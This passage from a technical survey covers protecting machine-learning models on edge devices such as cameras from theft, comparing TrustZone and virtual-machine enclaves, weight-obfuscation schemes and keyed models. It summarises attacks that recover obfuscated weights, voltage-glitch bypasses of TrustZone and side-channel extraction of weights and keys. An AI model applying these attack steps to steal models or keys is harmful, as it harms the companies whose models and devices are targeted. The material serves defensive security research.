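| Erasing the environment | 2.64 ms |

VECODI added 0.83 ms, or 0.07 per cent, to each inference, and the device has to set up the environment only once per session. But the comparison program also authenticated requests and signed results, so the 0.83 ms covers only isolating the model. A camera that currently does neither would slow down by more.

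VECODI needed 1,523 lines of code in the Secure World, compared with 34,865 for a version with the inference code inside. This code stays the same when the company changes its model or inference engine, so specialists could examine it thoroughly once.

As in SecureQNN, the prototype encrypted only the model's last three layers (38.6 KB), leaving the other 37.8 KB readable in flash. VECODI can protect an entire model, and this one would fit in the 192 KB of Normal World memory. Set-up time rose steadily from 19 ms for 5 KB of encrypted layers to 77 ms for about 39 KB, which suggests roughly 140 ms for the full 76 KB. The camera's 500 KB classifier would be too large for this board's working memory, so the company could encrypt only part of it.

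VECODI also limits how often someone can query the model, which makes it harder to copy the model through its answers. The company signs a permission for a certain number of inferences, and the Secure World counts them. This suits a medical sensor that takes a few readings a day. But a security camera running continuously at VECODI's speed would make about 74,000 inferences a day, so a limit low enough to prevent copying might also stop the camera from working.

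The researchers tried one example of each attack they had planned for. The chip raised a fault when Normal World code tried to read the protected weights, and the Secure World rejected a repeated request, a forged model identifier and a request over the limit. These tests confirm that the protections worked, but the researchers were checking their own design and did not look for new ways around it.

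### Virtual machines for larger models

Companies often want to run larger models on an accelerator such as a neural processing unit (NPU), which on most devices belongs to the Normal World. ASGARD runs the model in a virtual machine instead of TrustZone. A small trusted program, the hypervisor, gives the virtual machine its own memory that Android cannot read. It also gives the virtual machine direct control of the NPU, so the manufacturer's existing drivers work without changes.

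Moon and colleagues built ASGARD on a Rockchip RK3588S, a processor for Android devices, and tested six models that used between about 4 and 55 MB of memory. Inference took 1.4 per cent longer for MobileNetV1 but 34 per cent longer for the part of a small language model that generates text. The difference arose because the NPU cannot perform every operation, and the device had to switch to Android and back each time work returned to the main processor.

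The researchers then changed the order of the calculations so that the main processor could do several of these operations together. This cut the overhead from 34 per cent to 3.3 per cent. One object detector ran 1.4 per cent faster than without protection, probably because of the new order, which might also speed up an unprotected model.

Arm has designed its own successor, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which adds protected virtual machines called realms. Realms can use as much memory as the device has available. Neither the Normal World nor the Secure World can read a realm, so a flaw in OP-TEE would not expose the model.

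Siby and colleagues tested an early version with a small image classifier and found that a realm needed 1.7 times as many processor instructions as an ordinary virtual machine. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, tested eight models, from a 9 MB image classifier to a 1.2 GB chat model, and counted 17 to 22 per cent more instructions. Both studies used Arm's simulator because no processor with CCA existed at the time. The simulator counts instructions reliably but does not reproduce a real chip's memory delays, and the researchers warn against treating the percentages as running times.

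Abdollahi and colleagues also measured how much a realm helps against membership inference, an attack that tries to identify training data. An attacker who could see the weights was right 8.3 percentage points more often, on average, than one who could only query the model. The gap reached 34 points in one of the 18 comparisons, but in three of them the attacker without the weights did better.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose a way to protect large language models on phones that already have TrustZone, without keeping all the parameters in secure memory. Their system restores the parameters in stages as the model runs, and TrustZone's secure and normal worlds take turns using the NPU.

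### What the prototypes assume about delivery

Most of the prototypes assume that part of the route from the company's server to the enclave is safe, and their experiments usually start after the model has arrived.

| Source | Assumption about delivery | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* | Nobody intercepts or alters communication before or during the device's initial preparation | Loading encrypted programs, and running decrypted ones |
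| Kiri and colleagues | The company installs the first keys and code securely | A model they had installed by hand |
| Ménétrey and colleagues | An attacker may control the network | A transfer between two programs on one board |
| Siby and colleagues | The connection is already encrypted and safe from network attackers | Inference in a simulator |

The Ghent and Aalto assumption is reasonable if the company burns the fuse key in a secure factory. After that, the design assumes an attacker may control all the device's connections, including the one to the company, and relies on payload encryption to protect the model. But it offers no protection if the company sends the keys over a network when a customer first sets up the camera. An eavesdropper could record them and later decrypt every model encrypted for that device.

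VECODI's Secure World stores the hash and decryption key of the installed model, so for each update the company has to replace both securely, along with the model file. Kiri and colleagues mention that a trusted update program in the Secure World could do this, but they installed everything by hand to imitate a factory and left this step out of their timings. SUIT could deliver the new hash and key, because its manifest can carry a hash and a wrapped key. Someone would still have to build the combined system and test whether the microcontroller has room for it.

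The Ghent and Aalto, VECODI and WaTZ tests do not show what happens if the connection drops halfway through a download or the battery runs out during installation. They also do not cover fleet management problems, such as replacing a leaked key on thousands of cameras or updating devices that have been offline for months.

An attacker who controls the Normal World could also give the enclave an earlier version of the classifier, which would still have a valid signature. The steps in the Ghent and Aalto design include no version check, and Ménétrey and colleagues exclude attacks that restore old data from storage. Such an attack would not reveal the weights, but it could make the camera vulnerable again to adversarial examples that the update had fixed. SUIT's sequence numbers would prevent this if the enclave checked them and kept the latest number where the Normal World could not change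 it. VECODI blocks an old model once the Secure World has replaced that model's stored hash.

The prototypes also rely on the hardware to protect secret data. VECODI's threat model includes an attacker who reads the flash memory but excludes one who uses glitching, which disturbs the chip to cause errors, or measures its power use. The Ghent and Aalto researchers also exclude those methods, along with attacks on the connection between the processor and its memory. TrustZone does not encrypt that memory, as Ménétrey and colleagues acknowledge, so an attacker who reads the memory chips directly could copy the decrypted model while the enclave is using it.

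## Tests of split protection and obfuscation

Many models are too large for a secure enclave or need an accelerator that the enclave cannot use, so researchers have designed schemes to leave some or all of the weights in ordinary memory without making them useful to a thief. Other researchers have broken many of these schemes, usually by comparing the exposed weights with a public model.

The experiments measure protection by the accuracy of a thief's copy, which they compare with two reference copies. The white-box copy comes from an unprotected model. For the black-box copy, the thief ignores the exposed weights and trains the public model that the company started from on a small amount of labelled data. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten combinations of model and task with 1 per cent of the training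 data. The white-box copies averaged 91.1 per cent accuracy and the black-box copies 62.5 per cent. A perfect scheme would hold the thief to the black-box figure, but that figure can rise because a camera's owner can collect more data by showing it more pictures.

### Hiding some of the layers

DarkneTZ, a 2020 split-protection design for TrustZone, hides the deepest layers, those nearest the output. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* notes that this reduced the risk of membership inference, but that result concerns the privacy of the training data and does not show that the model is hard to copy. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists one system that hides the first layers and another that hides the middle ones. All of these designs leave the remaining weights readable, as did VECODI's prototype, which encrypted only the last three layers.

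*No Privacy Left Outside* (2024) showed why which layers a developer hides matters less than it seems. Many companies fine-tune a public model, which usually changes its weights only slightly, so an attacker who identifies the public model already has a good approximation of the hidden layers.

*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes the two steps of this kind of attack. The thief first builds a network with the same structure and copies the exposed weights into it. The thief then trains the whole network on a small labelled set, less than 1 per cent of the original training data, to restore the missing part. A thief attacking the camera could read the exposed layers from flash, take the others from the public model and train on pictures that the camera had labelled.

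TEESlice, designed by several of the 2024 study's researchers, separates the public and private parts of a model before training. The public part stays outside the enclave, which exposes only what a thief could download anyway. Training puts the company's own knowledge into small added pieces that run inside the enclave.

TEESlice requires the company to retrain its model and pass data in and out of the enclave at many layers. When Mao and colleagues compared three image classifiers on two datasets, the TEESlice versions ranged from 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the originals to 4.5 points more accurate. These figures measure the model's accuracy for customers, not how well a thief can copy it.

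A company that trains its classifier from scratch does not give the thief a public starting point, but it needs more data and computing time than fine-tuning would take.

### Reordering and scaling neurons

Another approach scrambles the weights but leaves them all exposed. A network's output does not depend on the order of its neurons, so a company can rearrange them if it adjusts the next layer to match. It can also multiply a neuron's weights by a positive number and divide the corresponding weights in the next layer by the same number.

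*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* gives the general rule for a hidden layer with weights *W* and offsets *b*, followed by a layer with weights *V*:

*W*′ = *DPW*, *b*′ = *DPb*, *V*′ = *VP*<sup>T</sup>*D*<sup>−1</sup>.

Here *P* reorders the neurons and *D* scales them. The rule works with ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero, because scaling by a positive number never changes a value's sign.

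Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons with weights (3, 4) and (5, 12), no offsets, and next-layer weights of 2 and 1. The company swaps the neurons, then scales the one that is now first by 2 and the other by 0.5.

| | Original | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron's weights | (3, 4) | (10, 24) |
| Second neuron's weights | (5, 12) | (1.5, 2) |
| Next-layer weights | 2 and 1 | 0.5 and 4 |
| Neuron values for the input (2, −1), after ReLU | 2 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
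| Output | 4 | 4 |

Every number in the file has changed, but the output stays the same and each neuron's weights still point in the same direction. The pair (1.5, 2) is half of (3, 4), so both lie on the same line from the origin.

A thief can measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose the public model has neurons with weights (3.1, 3.9) and (4.8, 12.1). The scrambled pair (1.5, 2) has a similarity of 0.9996 with the first and 0.965 with the second, so the thief matches it to the first. Real neurons often have hundreds of weights, and unrelated ones usually score close to 0, so the right match is much clearer.

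The thief then compares lengths and finds that the public neuron is about 1.99 times as long as the scrambled one. Multiplying the scrambled neuron, (1.5, 2), by 1.99 gives roughly (2.99, 3.99), very close to the secret original.

A thief would not need to do this with the file in the example, because it already gives correct answers on any computer. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* proposes this scrambling for a different purpose. If the device changed the order and scale at every start, an attacker who measured its power use would find it harder to average many measurements of the same calculation. In practice, rounding to 8-bit integers can disturb the scrambled model's results, and scaling fails with some other functions, including ReLU6, a version of ReLU that caps values at 6.

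To make a copied file useless, the device has to keep the unscrambling information in the enclave. TransLinkGuard does this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It reorders the weights of each layer and stores the secret ordering in the enclave. As the model runs, the enclave rearranges the data between layers to match. Without that step, the copied layers receive their inputs in the wrong order and produce nonsense. However, reordering does not change the directions of the weights.

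### Matching the arrows

*Game of Arrows*, a 2025 paper by Pengli Wang and colleagues, introduced ArrowMatch, an attack that exploits this weakness. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Game of Arrows* showed that five widely adopted schemes preserved the directions of the weights. ArrowMatch matches the exposed neurons to the public model by direction, then uses labelled data from queries to correct their lengths.

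An earlier paper, *GroupCover* (2024), reported the same similarity between public and private weights. It also found a flaw in schemes that alter only a few important weights. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) explains that a trained layer's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size, while altered weights form visible clusters. One such scheme, NNSplitter, changes 0.002 per cent of the weights. A thief who finds the altered weights can retrain only those and keep the rest.

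The *Game of Arrows* researchers also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions. For each neuron with weights *w*<sub>i</sub>, the exposed weights are

*p*<sub>i</sub>*w*<sub>i</sub> + *q*<sub>i</sub>*v*,

where *p*<sub>i</sub> and *q*<sub>i</sub> are secret numbers that differ between neurons and *v* is a secret mask that all the neurons in the layer share. ArrowCloak then shuffles the neurons. Sharing one mask keeps the enclave's work small. The enclave multiplies the input by *v* once, then subtracts the right multiple of the result from each neuron's answer. Its designers reported that ArrowMatch did little better against ArrowCloak than a black-box attack.

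The ArrowCloak paper also argued that undoing ArrowCloak was as hard as learning with errors, the mathematical problem behind encryption methods such as Kyber. Liu and colleagues found that the argument only rewrites ArrowCloak to look like learning with errors, when it would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve that problem. The published version also rounds the numbers in a way that breaks the equation the argument relies on.

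### Two attacks on ArrowCloak

A faulty proof does not by itself make a scheme easy to break, so Liu and colleagues built an attack, ArrowRevelio, which they published in August 2026. It exploits the shared mask in four steps:

1. Find the mask's direction. Every neuron in the layer contains some of *v*, so *v* is the strongest common pattern in the exposed weights. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds it to within 0.032 degrees.
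2. Remove that direction from both the exposed weights and the public model's weights.
3. Match the remaining weights by cosine similarity, using each neuron exactly once.
4. Estimate each neuron's scale and its share of the mask, and undo both.

The attack needs only the scrambled weights and the public model. Across six models, it put 99.92 to 100 per cent of the neurons back in the right order. The table shows the results for the three classifiers.

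| Model and task | Original accuracy | Rebuilt model's accuracy | Same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, sorting images into 100 classes | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, judging sentiment | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, judging sentiment | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

The complete attack on BERT took 11.5 seconds on a workstation. The copies of two image generators were less exact. In six example pairs, the copy of the emoji generator produced the same main subject as the original but with different details, such as accessories and background patterns.

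An obvious fix is to use more masks. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT and calculated how much work the enclave would have to do compared with running all the protected layers itself.

| Masks per layer | Rebuilt model gives the same answer | Enclave's work compared with running the layers itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
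| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

The task has two possible answers, so 48 per cent agreement is about as good as guessing. But by that point the enclave does as much arithmetic as it would if it ran the layers itself, which defeats the purpose of the scheme.

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a broader attack called Collapse. They showed that seven published schemes combine the same four operations: reordering, scaling, changing a few weights, and adding a mask built from a few directions. None of these completely hides the direction of a neuron's weight vector. Reordering and scaling don't change it, changing a few weights changes it only slightly, and the mask alters the vector only along the few directions it is built from.

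Many schemes change their secrets regularly so that an attacker cannot study one version for long. Collapse exploits these changes by collecting at least four differently scrambled versions of the same weights. It works out how their neurons correspond and uses the differences to isolate and remove the masks. It then matches the result to the public model and trains it on at most 1 per cent of the task data.

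The table gives average accuracies for the five schemes tested. "Ordinary training" means starting from the scrambled weights without trying to undo the scrambling.

| Scheme | Method | Copy from ordinary training | Copy from Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Changes a few weights | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | Adds a mask | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Scales | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Reorders | 41.0% | 90.6% |
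| ArrowCloak | Scales, adds a mask and reorders | 41.0% | 90.3% |

The scrambled weights look well protected against ordinary training, because a thief would do better to start from the public model and get 62.5 per cent. Collapse nearly reaches the white-box figure of 91.1 per cent against all five schemes. Zhou and colleagues ran each combination once and tested only how each scheme transforms the weights, not a complete device. Neither limitation is likely to change the conclusion for models with a known public ancestor, because the recovery is so large and consistent.

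Zhou and colleagues also propose a defence that blends each neuron's weights with those of others, so that no exposed neuron corresponds to a single original. Against this defence, the Collapse attack produced copies with an average accuracy of 62.2 per cent, about the black-box level. On one task, however, the copy reached 66.9 per cent, compared with 51.2 per cent for the black-box copy. The researchers acknowledge that they did not adapt the attack to the new defence. ArrowCloak passed the same kind of test against ArrowMatch but failed once researchers designed an attack specifically for it.

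### Amulet and MirageNet

Amulet, from December 2025, blends the weights much more thoroughly. The enclave replaces each layer's weights *W* with

*Q*<sub>in</sub><sup>−1</sup>*W*<sup>T</sup>*Q*<sub>out</sub>,

where *Q*<sub>in</sub> and *Q*<sub>out</sub> are secret matrices of random numbers and T means that rows and columns change places. Each exposed number now depends on every weight in the layer, so comparing directions with the public model should not work. The output mask of one layer is the input mask of the next, which lets the whole model run outside the enclave on scrambled data. The enclave acts only twice for each picture. It masks the picture at the start and unmasks the answer at the end, and it can return just the chosen class without the scores.

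Functions such as ReLU are harder to handle because they give the wrong result on blended numbers. Amulet temporarily replaces the blend with a shuffle, which ReLU can process correctly, and mixes in random values to hide the originals. These steps add large matrices to the model. ResNet-18, an image classifier, grew from 43 to 56 MB, and the larger ResNet-50 from 90 to 266 MB.

On a laptop with Intel's SGX enclave and an Nvidia graphics processor, models protected by Amulet predicted the same classes as the unprotected models but took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long. They were still eight to nine times faster than models run entirely in the enclave.

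Mao and colleagues support Amulet's security with a proof that the exposed weights reveal nothing about the originals. This cannot be exactly right for the masks they use, which contain random numbers between −1 and 1. If a company doubled all the weights in a layer, the exposed numbers would double too, so their size reveals something about the size of the originals. This leak is small and would not let anyone rebuild the model. The evidence for Amulet is mainly the proof and a comparison of statistical distributions. Amulet looks stronger than ArrowCloak, but it has not been tested against either of the 2026 attacks or any attack designed to break it.

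MirageNet, from January 2026, protects convolutional networks, the usual type for small image classifiers. These networks recognise features with small grids of weights called filters. MirageNet's method, ConvShatter, subtracts a secret combination of random filters from each real one. It then hides the random filters among decoys and shuffles the order. The enclave stores the details of these changes and uses them to correct each layer's results.

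Zheng and colleagues divided the accuracy of each stolen copy by that of a black-box copy, then averaged the results.

| Protection | Accuracy of the stolen copy relative to black-box |
|---|---|
| None | 2.60 |
| Magnitude | 2.44 |
| Soter | 2.25 |
| ShadowNet | 1.95 |
| GroupCover | 1.14 |
| ConvShatter | 0.56 |

A thief who gets a worse copy by using the scrambled weights can ignore them and make the black-box copy instead, so any value below 1 is effectively 1. ConvShatter's 0.56 therefore does not mean that it protects a model better than a perfect enclave would, and on this reading its advantage over GroupCover is fairly small. ConvShatter is also faster than GroupCover. With the AlexNet classifier, it processed about 72 per cent as many images per second as the enclave-and-GPU baseline, compared with 56 per cent for GroupCover.

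These results warrant caution, partly because the paper is an unfinished draft whose abstract still contains a note to fill in a percentage. The efficient version of the method also subtracts the same combination from every filter in a layer. A thief who subtracts one exposed filter from another cancels out that combination and gets the difference between the two originals, with only their channels out of order. ArrowRevelio exploited this kind of shared mask, and the tests did not include an attack that looks for it.

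### Obfuscation without an enclave

On a microcontroller without an enclave, a company can still try to make the model hard to find and understand. ModelObfuscator (2023) disguises a TensorFlow Lite model's names and structure and supplies a modified inference engine that can still run it. CustomDLCoder (2024) replaces the model file with a generated program that performs the same calculations, so a search for the TFL3 marker would find nothing.

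*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both tools and concluded that they protect models only partially. It found that ModelObfuscator resists automatic conversion but not an attacker who analyses the accompanying code. The paper promotes a competing method, but the weakness is inherent in the approach. The camera has to perform the right calculations with the right weights, so everything needed to reconstruct the model is somewhere in its software or memory. A thief can also copy the whole program and run it without understanding it.

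The protection therefore depends partly on how long reverse engineering takes, and AI is reducing that time. In October 2026, 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the compiled programs, which used to take volunteer teams years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, from the same month, explains that the task suits AI agents because they can automatically check their result against the original.

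These reports concern games, but an agent can check its reconstruction of a disguised model in the same way, by feeding the same picture to the reconstruction and the original program and comparing the scores. A small classifier is also much simpler than a game, since it mostly repeats a few standard operations. DeMistify had already automated some of the work on phone apps before these tools appeared. A company should therefore treat renaming or code conversion as a delay that will probably get shorter each year.

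### Models that need a secret key

A keyed model gives accurate answers only on hardware that holds the right key. In HPNN, a 2020 scheme, the company trains the model together with a key that locks a random set of neurons. Goldstein, Patil and colleagues (2021) point out in *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* that HPNN requires retraining the model from scratch for every new key. That would be impractical for 100,000 cameras with individual keys.

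Their own scheme needs no retraining. The company swaps some of the filters in each layer of a finished model. The pairs that might have been swapped are on a list that can be public, and each bit of the secret key records whether one pair was swapped. The device's NPU holds the key and puts the filters back in place as it loads them.

Goldstein and colleagues simulated this in software. When models locked with a 32-bit key were not unlocked, accuracy fell by 22 per cent for AlexNet, 17 per cent for ResNet18 and 62 per cent for ResNet50. Swapping only rows or columns within filters reduced accuracy by no more than 2 per cent with keys of up to 64 bits, so some locked copies would still be fairly useful. The researchers suggest that a small loss could be an advantage, because the thief may not notice that the model is locked.

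The paper reports that the scheme withstood brute-force guessing and a genetic algorithm, which improves its guesses step by step. But swapping filters doesn't change their contents, so if the company fine-tuned a public model, a thief could compare each listed pair with the public version and see which filters had moved, much as ArrowMatch does.

Attackers have also recovered information about the HPNN key without reading it from the hardware. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* describes a 2024 attack that combined the locked model's structure and weights with queries to a working device. The attack needed the device's output scores, so a device that reports only "person" or "no person" would be harder to attack this way.

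### A different model on each device

Zhang and colleagues proposed VeilNN in October 2026. Even if a thief gets a working model, the method is meant to prevent adversarial examples made with that copy from fooling the rest of the fleet. The company creates a variant of the model for each device by adding neurons, changing weights slightly, and splitting or merging layers.

The paper's abstract reports an average defence success of 49.19 per cent, meaning the share of adversarial examples made on one device that failed on others. The average covers five attack methods and a chosen range of obfuscation strengths. Success ranged from 44 per cent against projected gradient descent, the method used against SafetyCore, to 58 per cent against a simpler one-step attack. The paper also describes the 49.19 per cent as a reduction in the attack's success rate, which would be true only if every attack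 had succeeded without the defence.

The variants were on average 3.3 per cent less accurate than the original at these strengths. Retraining a separate model for each device also gave useful protection, blocking 30 to 44 per cent of the attacks, depending on their strength, compared with 35 to 57 per cent for VeilNN.

Adversarial examples made with the company's original model fooled 80 per cent of the variants, compared with 46 per cent for those made with a single variant. The company therefore has to guard the original as carefully as before. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an attacker could reconstruct the original weights by comparing variants from several devices. They rearrange the layers to make this harder, but their main results do not show how protection changes with the number of variants an attacker collects. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* calls for this measurement on the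 grounds that the benefit should shrink as the attacker captures more devices.

### What an interceptor gets

All these schemes were designed mainly against an attacker who holds the device. They may also help against a network attacker, depending on whether the company applies them before or after delivery. The table assumes the company sends the file without payload encryption.

| Scheme | What someone who intercepts the file gets |
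|---|---|
| Split protection | The whole model, unless the company encrypts the hidden layers separately |
| ArrowCloak, applied before delivery | Scrambled weights that ArrowRevelio can restore with the public model |
| Amulet, applied before delivery | Blended weights without the masks |
| ModelObfuscator or CustomDLCoder | A model or program that runs, if the thief also has any modified engine it needs |
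| Keyed model | A less accurate model, unless the thief also gets the key |
| VeilNN | A working variant |

Amulet normally blends the weights only after they reach the enclave, so it relies on encryption to protect them during the download. Mao and colleagues note that the server could do the blending if it shared the masks with the device. The keyed schemes suit delivery best because the file is already locked when it leaves the company. The 2024 attack on HPNN also needs a working device to query, which someone who only records the download lacks. The company still has to deliver the key securely, and Goldstein and colleagues propose public-key encryption for that.

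Giving every camera a different version can help an intruder on a gateway. If the company scrambled the same weights separately for each camera, the gateway's cache could supply the several versions that Collapse requires. With VeilNN, the cache could supply many variants to compare. In either case, the intruder would not have to capture any cameras.

Payload encryption prevents all of this more reliably, because knowing the public model does not help anyone break AES. If the company already uses it, also scrambling or locking the model matters in transit only if the content key leaks. Someone who had recorded the encrypted file could then decrypt it but would still have to unscramble or unlock the model. This helps most if the secret needed to do so is stored separately from the key that unwraps the content key, so that an attacker who extracts one from a camera does not also get the other.

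## Laboratory attacks on keys and running models

A camera that receives an encrypted model still has to decrypt it and calculate with the weights on a chip that its owner can open and measure. Researchers with laboratory equipment have read protected memory on commercial microcontrollers in about a day. Copying a whole model by measuring the chip while it runs is much harder. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a trained model of realistic depth from an edge device.

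### Measurements, faults and memory buses

A chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the data it processes, and a side-channel attack uses these variations to work out secret data. In the most common kind, correlation analysis, the attacker gives the device known inputs and records its power use or emissions during each calculation. The attacker then tests every possible value of one secret number to find which best predicts these recordings, called traces.

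Suppose a chip uses more power when the result of a multiplication contains more binary ones, and the attacker has narrowed a weight down to 3 or 5.

| Input | Result if the weight is 3 | Binary ones | Result if the weight is 5 | Binary ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 | 25 | 3 |
| 7 | 21 | 3 | 35 | 3 |

If processing input 5 uses the most power and processing inputs 1 and 3 uses the least, the weight is probably 3. Real power traces are so noisy that the attacker may need thousands or millions of them. A network adds up its products step by step, so an attacker who knows the first weight can predict the running total and test values for the second. The same method can recover an encryption key one byte at a time.

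Fault injection, such as the voltage glitches used against Tesla's Autopilot computer, can make a chip skip an instruction. If that instruction would have locked a region of memory or rejected an invalid signature, the attacker may be able to read the key or the whole decrypted model.

An attacker can also tap the memory bus, the wires between the processor and a separate memory chip. If the data on the bus is unencrypted, they can copy the weights directly. Encryption hides the data but not necessarily which addresses the processor uses and when. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) describes an attack that used these access patterns to reconstruct the structure and parameters of encrypted models on AI accelerators.

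### Microcontrollers

*Model theft attack against a tinyML application* (Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2024) describes one of the simplest thefts from a small chip, which required no measurements. The researchers copied a small digit-recognition network from X-HEEP, an open-source microcontroller that they emulated on a programmable chip. They had planted a bug in the application that let an attacker run code by sending an overlong input. Finding the right memory address took about 30 minutes. Their code then sent the contents of the data memory out through the serial port, and they located the model by its TFL3 marker.

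The theft was easy because X-HEEP let any program read all of its memory. Porsia and colleagues explain that ordinary memory protection, which other chips based on the same processor design can include, would have stopped it. Encrypting the model for delivery would not have helped if the device then kept a decrypted copy in the same memory.

TrustZone provides stronger separation, but it depends on settings that the Secure World writes when the device starts. *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* (Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi, 2023) used voltage glitches to skip the instructions that write these settings. It tested four commercial microcontrollers with TrustZone, two from NXP and one each from STMicroelectronics and Atmel. These chips check memory accesses in more than one place, so a single glitch is not enough. The NXP chips also store critical settings twice to detect faults.

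The researchers therefore built a tool that injects several glitches in one run. Searching for the right moments for all four glitches at once would have taken far too long, so they found each moment separately and then combined the glitches. The attack on the NXP chips took about a day on average and let Normal World software read secure memory. The other two chips needed fewer glitches. In their conference slides, Saß and colleagues list secret keys among the things an attacker could read.

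An attacker has to know something about the firmware, attach wires to the board and sometimes remove components. They can find the glitch timings on an identical chip that they can reprogram, then use them on the camera. The STMicroelectronics chip has the same type of processor core as the VECODI prototype, whose designers excluded glitching from their threat model. The same approach might therefore expose VECODI's decryption key.

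Glitches also threaten the larger processors in phones and Linux-based cameras. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) reports that the security company NCC Group found a way to skip a signature check while a MediaTek processor was starting, which might let an attacker load their own enclave software. Some attacks work without physical access to the device. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* describes CLKSCREW, which broke TrustZone by using software to misuse the processor's power controls.

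Measuring weights is slower. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered one 32-bit weight exactly from a microcontroller running a network with 67 weights. They needed 171 traces for a 99 per cent success rate, after first recording 50,000 practice traces on the same board with known weights. The firmware also signalled the start of each calculation, and the attackers chose the input to the target weight. A real camera would not be designed to provide that signal or that control over inputs.

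### Jetson boards

Nvidia's Jetson boards are small computers for robots and cameras. Their graphics processors perform many calculations at once, which makes it harder to pick out the signal from a single weight. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) still recovered weights from two Jetson boards. They removed the heat sinks, placed an electromagnetic probe beside small components near the processor and recorded its emissions with a fast oscilloscope.

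| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Time spent recording | 10 days | 1 day |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 from two layers | 316 from one layer |

The researchers attacked EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of parameters. After recording and aligning the traces, they needed about six minutes to compute each 16-bit weight. At that rate, 9,564 parameters would take 40 days on one machine, although the work is easy to split across many. They thought copying the whole model was beyond their own computing resources but within those of a well-funded company or state.

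A later attack needed far fewer traces. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on a Jetson Orin Nano. They modelled the combined emissions of a group of calculations using the same weight, instead of treating all but one as noise. The paper reports an average of 100,000 traces in one place and 300,000 in another. For one weight, combining signals from three moments in each trace reduced the number to just over 10,000. The attackers again chose the inputs, setting some to zero so that each result depended on only one weight.

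The *Kraken* researchers also pointed an antenna at a desktop graphics card running a small language model and detected leakage through glass from up to 100 cm away. Their statistical tests show that the card's emissions change when a weight changes, which is much easier to establish than the weight's value. The result suggests that attackers may not always need to open a device, but the test used a powerful desktop card, not a battery-powered camera.

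### Why the key is the easier target

The *BarraCUDA* experiment used random weights instead of trained ones. Qaiss and colleagues reproduced it in a simulation. Like the earlier researchers, they found each new weight using the correct values of all the previous ones, which a thief would not have. They recovered 86 per cent of the tested weights in the first layer and 76 per cent in the second.

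They then simulated a trained EfficientNet-B0 with the same level of noise but without that help. From 12.24 million traces, the attack recovered only 34 per cent of the 864 weights in the first layer and 5 of the 288 tested in the second.

Trained networks resist this attack for two reasons:

- **Less variety in deeper layers.** A classifier gradually discards details that do not affect its answer. Many values in the later layers are zero for almost every picture, and an attacker learns nothing about a weight when its input is zero.
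- **Rounding.** In 16-bit floating point, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125. If the running total is 8 and the next product is 0.003, the total stays at 8. Many possible weights then give the same result, so the attacker can't tell which is right.

However, a thief doesn't need an exact copy. Without noise, Qaiss and colleagues could build a copy as accurate as the original from 5,000 traces for an 8-layer network and 20,000 for an 11-layer one. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to extract, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computing alone cost more than $5,000. A partial copy was still useful, because keeping the recovered early layers and training the rest took less training data and produced more effective adversarial examples than training a model from scratch.

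These results may overstate how safe the 500 KB camera classifier is. Its weights are 8-bit integers with only 256 possible values each, so the rounding problem largely disappears. Qaiss and colleagues did not test integer models and acknowledge that such models may be easier to extract. Microcontrollers also perform fewer operations in parallel than graphics processors. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work that retrieved networks from several microcontrollers by measuring their power use.

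A thief may prefer to attack the encryption key, since decrypting the model gives them every weight exactly. In the noise-free simulation, recovering a complete AES key took fewer than ten traces, compared with more than 150,000 for an exact copy of even a simple network. The gap on a real chip would depend on its noise and on any protection in its AES hardware, but the thief would still need to recover only 16 bytes for a 128-bit key, compared with half a million weights for the classifier.

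Decrypting the delivered 500 KB file gives an attacker 31,250 AES operations to measure, all using the same content key, and the camera may repeat them at every start. The wrapping key is more valuable but is used much less, because AES Key Wrap needs only 12 AES operations to unwrap a 128-bit content key. A company therefore has good reason to keep the wrapping key in protected hardware and use it as rarely as possible.

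### Attacks on server memory

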